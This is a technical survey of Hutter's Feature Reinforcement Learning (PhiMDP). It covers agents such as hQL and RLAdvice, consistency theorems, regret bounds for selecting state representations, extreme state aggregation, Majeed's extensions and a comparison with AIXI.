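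Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees*, allowed branches to loop back to an earlier point in the tree. As the agent reads back through identical stretches of corridor, it stays in the loop until it reaches the sign, so a small tree can cover a corridor of any length. The new agent matched the earlier one on tasks that needed only a short memory. On the T-maze, it did better than methods based on long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which are neural networks with internal cells that can hold a value over many steps. Bram Bakker had introduced the LSTM approach in *Reinforcement learning with long short term memory* (2001), and his networks handled corridors of up to 70 cells.

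The loops help when the observations between the clue and its use are repetitive, as in a corridor. If those observations varied unpredictably, the tree would need a loop for each of them, and the search would have to find every loop.

### Many possible observations

A Pocman observation has 16 bits, so if a context tree branches on whole observations, a single split creates 65,536 new states. The 2011 agent could not handle this many states, most of which it would never visit.

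In the 2013 paper that introduced the value-based cost, Daswani and colleagues presented hQL, an agent that can work without a table of states. It uses yes-or-no features such as "the third bit of the observation two steps ago was 1", gives each feature a weight, and adds up the weights of the active features to estimate a Q-value. The annealing search adds or removes one feature at a time, so the agent can pick out the few bits that matter.

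On the small tasks, Daswani and colleagues ran each agent 30 times and this time reported error bars. In the cheese maze, hQL with an ordinary tree learned fastest and used as few as 16 states, while an agent with Hutter's original cost converged only near the end of the test. The agents differed little on Tiger, where both costs led to the same seven-state tree. Its states record two observations, and the paper plots as optimal the policy of listening until the last two hints agree. By the calculation used above, this policy earns about 0.67 per step, well below 1.08. The small tree saves parameters but can't express the best policy, because two hints are not enough to tell which door leads by two.

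Pocman was the main test. The paper gives these figures for computing resources:

| Agent | Cores | Memory | Time | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 96 bits of memory | 8 | 32 GB | 60 hours | 100,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 48 bits of memory | 8 | 14.5 GB | 49.5 hours | 350,000 |
| hQL with features | 1 | 0.4 GB | 17.5 hours | 350,000 |

The full version of the competing agent ran out of memory, so the comparison of rewards used the 48-bit version, which looks back two steps and plans two steps ahead, while hQL could look back four. Daswani and colleagues argued that the shorter setting might even help on Pocman, where a player can do well by reacting to adjacent squares. They could do only one run and judged the rewards comparable.

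Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter made a stronger claim in their 2014 review, writing that hQL "outperformed" MC-AIXI-CTW on Pocman, and Daswani also described its performance as better in his thesis. The 2013 experiment supports the claim that hQL uses less memory and time, since the difference is too large to be an accident of one run. But it is weak evidence about which agent plays better, because it compared hQL with a reduced version of MC-AIXI-CTW in a single run.

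### States with internal structure

Hutter had proposed another way to scale up in 2009, in a companion paper on feature dynamic Bayesian networks. In this version a state is a list of features, and each feature's next value depends on only a few of the current features, called its parents. Twenty yes-or-no features form about a million states, so a full table of transition probabilities would have about 10¹² entries for each action, but if every feature has three parents, 160 probabilities per action are enough.

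But the agent has to discover the parents. Each of the twenty features could depend on any subset of the twenty, which gives more than a million candidate sets per feature. The 2014 review notes that finding the best structure is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Limiting each feature to at most three parents makes the problem easier, leaving 1,351 candidate sets per feature. However, the agent would have to repeat the search for every map it considers, because a new map means new features. The review called this "computationally problematic", and none of the agents it lists as successes uses such a network.

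### Atari games

In 2014 the group named Atari games as the next big challenge. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console, had become a common test for learning agents. Its creators had found that UCT, a planner that tries out moves in a copy of the game, far outplayed agents that learned from experience using a weighted sum of features.

Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter planned to use UCT as a teacher. UCT would play a game and estimate the future reward of each action, and their agent would learn to predict these estimates from features of the screen. Since a perfect player never shows how to recover from a mistake, they forced UCT to make some bad moves. Early results suggested that the features were good enough to predict the estimates, although only on the training data.

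*Reinforcement learning with value advice* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) presented the finished algorithm, RLAdvice, and tested it on three games. In his thesis, Daswani explains that the agent needed a teacher because, in a very large environment, finding a good representation requires systematic exploration, which itself requires a good representation. The teacher solves this problem by supplying the values during training.

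This made the original problem easier, because UCT requires a simulator of the game and Hutter's agent was meant to work without one.

### Neural networks

Meanwhile, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind had combined Q-learning with a deep neural network that learned features from the Atari screen. Their 2015 paper in *Nature* became the model for much later work. The same approach extends to networks with memory. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, keeps a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous list and the latest observation. This list is a function of the history, so the network computes a feature map in Hutter's sense, with continuous values instead of a small set of labels. Hutter had listed recurrent networks among the ways to represent maps in 2009.

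ΦMDP searches for a map by proposing a change, rescoring the map on the stored history, and keeping or rejecting the result. Gradient descent instead calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the prediction error, and adjusts all the weights at once. A programmer can therefore train millions of weights without a clever way of proposing maps, which was the first of the two problems Hutter had left open. However, the network provides no compact list of states for which a planner could compute an exact solution, and no code length for judging when a simpler map would be enough.

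Learning what to remember is still an active research problem. An AIhub article about Onno Eberhard's *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) compares two simple kinds of memory. A sliding window holds the last few observations, like the maps in Hutter's coin-flip example. A memory trace is a running average in which older observations fade. A trace that fades quickly is equivalent to a window for functions that do not change too steeply, but one that fades slowly can do much better. On the T-maze, the difficulty of learning grows exponentially with corridor length for a window, but only polynomially for a trace.

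## What has been proved, and the place of ΦMDP in universal AI research

In 2010, Hutter and Sunehag proved that minimising a cost of the kind used in ΦMDP eventually selects maps that predict as well as possible. This partly answers whether minimising Cost leads to a good map in general, which tests on a few small tasks cannot show. Their main theorem is about forecasting a sequence of symbols and does not include actions.

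### The consistency theorem

The theorem applies to maps that are finite-state machines, which compute each new state from the previous state and the latest symbol. The machines must also have bounded memory, so that a fixed number of recent symbols determines the state. The Markov trees of the 2011 agent meet this condition, but the looping trees do not, because they can retain information from a sign across a corridor of any length.

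For each map, the agent counts the transitions between states and the symbols that occur in each state. These frequencies define a probability model of the sequence, and the map's score is

Cost = −log P(y₁…yₙ) + pen(n, S)

Here P is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. The penalty pen grows with n and with the number of states S, but more slowly than n, so pen/n approaches zero. Hutter's penalty of ½ log n bits per parameter meets these conditions.

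Suppose the agent compares finitely many such maps, and the data come from a machine of the same kind that can reach every state from every other. Then, with probability 1, after some time N the map with the lowest Cost is always one whose frequencies converge to the optimal parameters for predicting the sequence.

The proof starts from the fact that, under these assumptions, the frequency of every finite string of symbols converges. Each transition of a bounded-memory machine corresponds to certain finite strings, so the transition frequencies converge too, and so does the average number of bits per symbol that each map needs. If one map needs C bits per symbol more than another, its code for the data is eventually longer by about C·n bits. The difference in penalties grows more slowly than n, so it cannot offset this gap forever. Because there are finitely many maps, a single value of N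 works for all of them.

For example, suppose a small map uses 0.01 more bits per symbol than the best map, but the best map has 100 more parameters. After n symbols, the best map's penalty is larger by 50 log n bits. At 1,000 symbols, this adds 498 bits while the better coding saves only 10, so the small map has the lower Cost. From about 82,000 symbols on, the best map has the lower Cost. But the agent does not know C, and the theorem puts no bound on N, so the agent can never tell whether it has seen enough data.

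An infinite class of maps, such as context trees of any depth, needs a penalty large enough to keep ever larger maps from being selected because they fit noise. Hutter and Sunehag conjectured but did not prove that the usual penalty of ½ log n per parameter is enough.

Hutter and Sunehag also extended the theorem to agents that act, with ICost as the score. This version assumes that the proportion of times the agent takes each action in each state of the environment converges, and that every state can be reached from every other whatever those proportions are. Taken literally, the second assumption excludes a maze in which an agent could push against a wall forever. The first is awkward too, because a learning agent changes its behaviour whenever it changes its map. They left the choice of actions to later work.

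Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees good predictions, not high rewards. It is therefore compatible with the fact that ICost favors the blind map in the matching problem. When the agent acts at random, the rewards are a series of fair coin flips, which the blind map describes perfectly.

### Bounds on lost reward

The alternative is to judge maps by the reward they bring in. Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2013), in *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, which they first presented at a conference in 2011, gave the agent a finite list of candidate maps. At least one map on the list must yield an MDP, but they assumed nothing about the others. They measured performance by regret, which after T steps is

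regret = T·ρ* − (r₁ + … + r_T)

where ρ* is the average reward per step of the best policy for the best map that yields an MDP. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Their algorithm, BLB, works in stages of doubling length. In a stage of τ steps, it first spends τ^(2/3) steps trying each map for an equal time, treating each as if it yielded an MDP. It then adopts the map with the highest cautious estimate of average reward, and drops it for the rest of the stage if the rewards fall too far short. The regret after T steps grows in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so the regret per step shrinks towards zero.

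BLB can keep using a wrong map as long as it yields as much reward as the right one would, without ever identifying which map is right. The algorithm therefore doesn't need a statistical test of the Markov property, which would require assumptions about how the wrong maps violate it. In the matching problem, the blind map would yield an average reward of one half per step in its trial, while the observation map would soon yield almost 1. BLB would therefore come to select the observation map, even though the coin is unpredictable.

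The bound also contains a constant that can be as large as 2ᴰ. The diameter D is the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. With a diameter of 30, the constant could exceed a billion.

In *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the equal trials with optimism. Their algorithm, OMS, calculates each map's reward under the most favourable MDP compatible with the data, subtracts a penalty for complexity, and picks the map with the highest result. They announced a regret of order √T, which is the best possible rate even for an agent that knows the right map.

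In 2019, Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues reported in *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that a mistake in the analysis of an earlier algorithm, on which OMS relied, also invalidated the proof for OMS. Their replacement, UCB-MS, achieves √T regret. Like OMS, it picks the most promising map, and it eliminates that map if the rewards fall short by more than a bound proved for maps that yield an MDP. If it does not know the diameter, it starts with a low guess and doubles it each time it eliminates every map, which avoids the constant of 2ᴰ.

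Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko had meanwhile dropped the assumption that some map on the list is exactly right. In *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), they call a map an ε-approximation if its states resemble the true ones and it merges only histories whose expected rewards and transition probabilities match within tolerances set by ε. They proved that acting on such a map can lose reward of order εD at every step, and gave an example in which the loss exceeds εD/56. More experience cannot remove this loss, because it comes from the map itself. The faulty proof does not affect the example, which is a direct calculation with three states, but the same fault does affect the regret bound for their learning algorithm, OAMS.

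The table summarises the rates, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. IBLB is an extension of BLB to infinite lists of maps.

| Algorithm | Candidate maps | Regret after T steps | Proof, as of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLB | Finite list, at least one yields an MDP | T^(2/3), plus a constant of up to 2ᴰ | Stands |
| IBLB | Infinite list, at least one yields an MDP | T^(2/3) | Stands |
| OMS | Finite list, at least one yields an MDP | √T | Invalid |
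| OAMS | Finite list of approximations | √T, plus about εD per step | Affected by the same mistake |
| UCB-MS | Finite list, at least one yields an MDP | √T | Stands |

These results provide the finite-time guarantees about reward that the consistency theorem lacks, but they are of little use for the large classes of maps that ΦMDP agents search. If all maps have S states and there are A actions, the regret bound for UCB-MS after T steps is of order D·S·√(|Φ|·A·T), where |Φ| is the number of maps. An environment with two actions and two observations already has about 210 billion context trees that look back three steps. Since regret after T steps cannot exceed T, the bound would be trivial for at least the first 210 billion steps. UCB-MS would also have to compute a policy for each tree. Ortner and colleagues improved the dependence on the number of states for nested maps, but described the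 right dependence on the number of maps as an open problem.

### States that do not form an MDP

The consistency theorem and the regret bounds both take an MDP, or something close to one, as the target. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, showed that this is stricter than necessary. Two histories h and h̃ may share a state if their optimal Q-values are nearly equal for every action a:

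|Q*(h,a) − Q*(h̃,a)| ≤ ε

The condition places no demand on which states come next. The agent simply behaves as if the states formed an MDP. For each state and action, it averages the transition probabilities over the histories that share the state, and solves the resulting "surrogate" MDP. Counting transitions produces such an average under weak conditions. If V*(h) is the best achievable discounted reward after history h, and V(h) is what the surrogate's optimal policy earns, then

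V*(h) − V(h) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)²

The proof first bounds δ, the largest gap between a state's Q-value in the surrogate and the true Q-value of any history mapped to that state. The Bellman equation computes a Q-value from the values one step later. Those are wrong by at most δ, which discounting reduces to γδ, and averaging over the histories in a state adds at most ε. So δ ≤ γδ + ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1−γ). An agent that chooses actions by the surrogate's Q-values can therefore lose up to 2ε/(1−γ) with a single choice, because it may overrate one action and underrate another. Summing the discounted losses over all steps gives the second factor of 1/(1−γ).

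Hutter illustrates the result with four raw states that a map reduces to two. The process always moves to the other group from raw state 10, but only half the time from 00, which is in the same group as 10. The reduced states are therefore far from Markov. But 00 gives a small immediate reward that exactly offsets the expected delay. With γ = 0.9, both raw states have a value of 4.74, so merging them does no harm.

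Merging histories only because they have the same best action is unsafe. In another of Hutter's examples, action α gives a reward of 1/6 in one raw state and 1 in the other, while β gives 0 and 1/2, so α is better in both. But α always leads to the first state, while β leads to each state half the time. If a map merges the two states, the agent's recorded rewards average 1/6 for α and 1/4 for β, so an agent that cares only about the next reward picks β, the wrong action.

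Under Hutter's condition, a good Φ must keep whatever affects the value of an action and may discard everything else, even information that would make its own states easier to predict. In the matching problem, the observation map meets the condition with ε = 0, while the blind map merges histories whose Q-values differ by a full reward. A map may also drop a bit that is irrelevant to reward, however predictable. The condition therefore avoids both faults that researchers found in Cost, and it supports Daswani and colleagues' 2013 decision to score maps by values.

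It also limits how many states an agent could ever need. Imagine a map that rounds the list of optimal Q-values to a grid and uses the result as the state. For a policy within ε′ of the optimum, the number of states is at most

(3 / (ε′(1−γ)³))^|A|

where |A| is the number of actions. The bound is the same for every environment, however complicated. It is not small, though. With γ = 0.9, two actions and a permitted loss of 1 out of a maximum value of 10, it comes to 9 million states, and with four actions to 81 trillion. The tolerance ε also has to be tight. At γ = 0.99, merging histories whose values differ by 0.01 gives a loss bound of 200, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 100.

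An agent cannot build this map directly, because it would need to know the optimal Q-values already, which would make the map unnecessary. It also cannot judge a map by solving the surrogate MDP alone, since even a map with a single state satisfies its own Bellman equation exactly. Hutter proposed comparing maps with finer versions of themselves. If splitting the states changes neither the Q-values nor the best actions, the agent should keep the coarser map. In the matching problem, splitting the blind map's one state by the coin changes both, so the agent would reject the blind map. Hutter worked this out only for unlimited data. He thought that BLB and its successors could supply the guarantees for limited data, but their bounds are for average reward rather than the discounted reward in his theorems.

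### Majeed's extensions

Sultan Majeed, a doctoral student of Hutter's, extended this work in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021). He proved that Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values whenever all histories in a state have exactly the same optimal Q-values. The proof assumes that every state of the reduced process can be reached from every other, that rewards are bounded, and that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Earlier proofs required an MDP, or a map that merges states with equal Q-values in a finite MDP. Majeed's proof allows rules that change over time and infinitely many underlying situations.

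The theorem helps explain why Q-learning often works on problems that are not MDPs. ΦMDP agents benefit from this, since the trees they find rarely produce an exact MDP. But Majeed proved convergence only for exactly equal values, and a learned tree will usually satisfy that condition only approximately.

He also reduced the number of states an agent may need. An agent with 16 actions can choose among them by making four yes-or-no decisions in a row. When decisions are split this way, Hutter's bound on the number of states depends logarithmically, rather than exponentially, on the number of actions.

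Hutter had also hoped to use fewer states by storing only the optimal value and one optimal action for each group of histories. This works when the values in a group are exactly equal, but in 2014 he could not prove that it works when they are only approximately equal. Majeed reports that Hutter's 2016 journal version contains a counterexample. Majeed's variant stores all nearly optimal actions instead of one. He conjectures that this is enough, and a search through randomly generated MDPs found no counterexample.

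### ΦMDP compared with AIXI

Hutter presented ΦMDP as a practical, scaled-down version of AIXI. Both agents learn from their whole history and favour simple explanations, but AIXI also gives weight to lower-ranked explanations, while ΦMDP uses only the best one.

AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW plan with a weighted mixture of explanations, while a ΦMDP agent acts on one map. Suppose two trees predict the same data, and one has a total code length three bits shorter. A Bayesian mixture gives them weights of 8/9 and 1/9. If the favoured tree predicts a gain of 10 from some action and the other predicts a loss of 100, the expected result is a loss of about 2, so an agent that plans with the mixture does not take the action. An agent that has selected the favoured tree expects a gain of 10 and takes it.

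A mixture also gives a guarantee for prediction that holds at every time, not only after an unknown time N. If a tree starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture needs at most 10 bits more than that tree to encode a history of any length. A selected map has no comparable guarantee early on, when the data may still favour a map that is too small.

In return, planning with a single selected model takes much less computation. In 2011, Nguyen and colleagues found it encouraging that an agent which "simply picks one single model" could compete with a method as sophisticated as MC-AIXI-CTW.

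AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW also predict every observation. ΦMDP was meant to avoid this, although its context trees in effect encode the observations too. A model of the observations needs more data and memory, but it would remain useful if the agent's goal changed.

AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own mixture by definition. A ΦMDP agent does not inherit this optimality. The consistency theorem covers only its predictions, and the regret bounds apply to algorithms that choose maps differently. More computing power would not turn ΦMDP into AIXI, because ΦMDP still selects a single map when it searches a larger class. MC-AIXI-CTW is a closer approximation to AIXI, since deeper trees and more simulations bring it nearer to the best Bayesian agent for context trees, although that agent's mixture is still far narrower than one over all computable environments.

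Later work has used feature maps more to make AIXI's setting manageable than to approximate AIXI. Majeed starts from the same unrestricted histories, observes that existing proposals for universal agents are usually incomputable or intractable, and adds a map so that the agent can plan with a limited number of states. He calls this framework "a pathway to a scalable artificial general intelligence". Most of his theorems, however, concern what an agent can do once it has a suitable map, and he describes what he offers on learning one as "a series of ideas".
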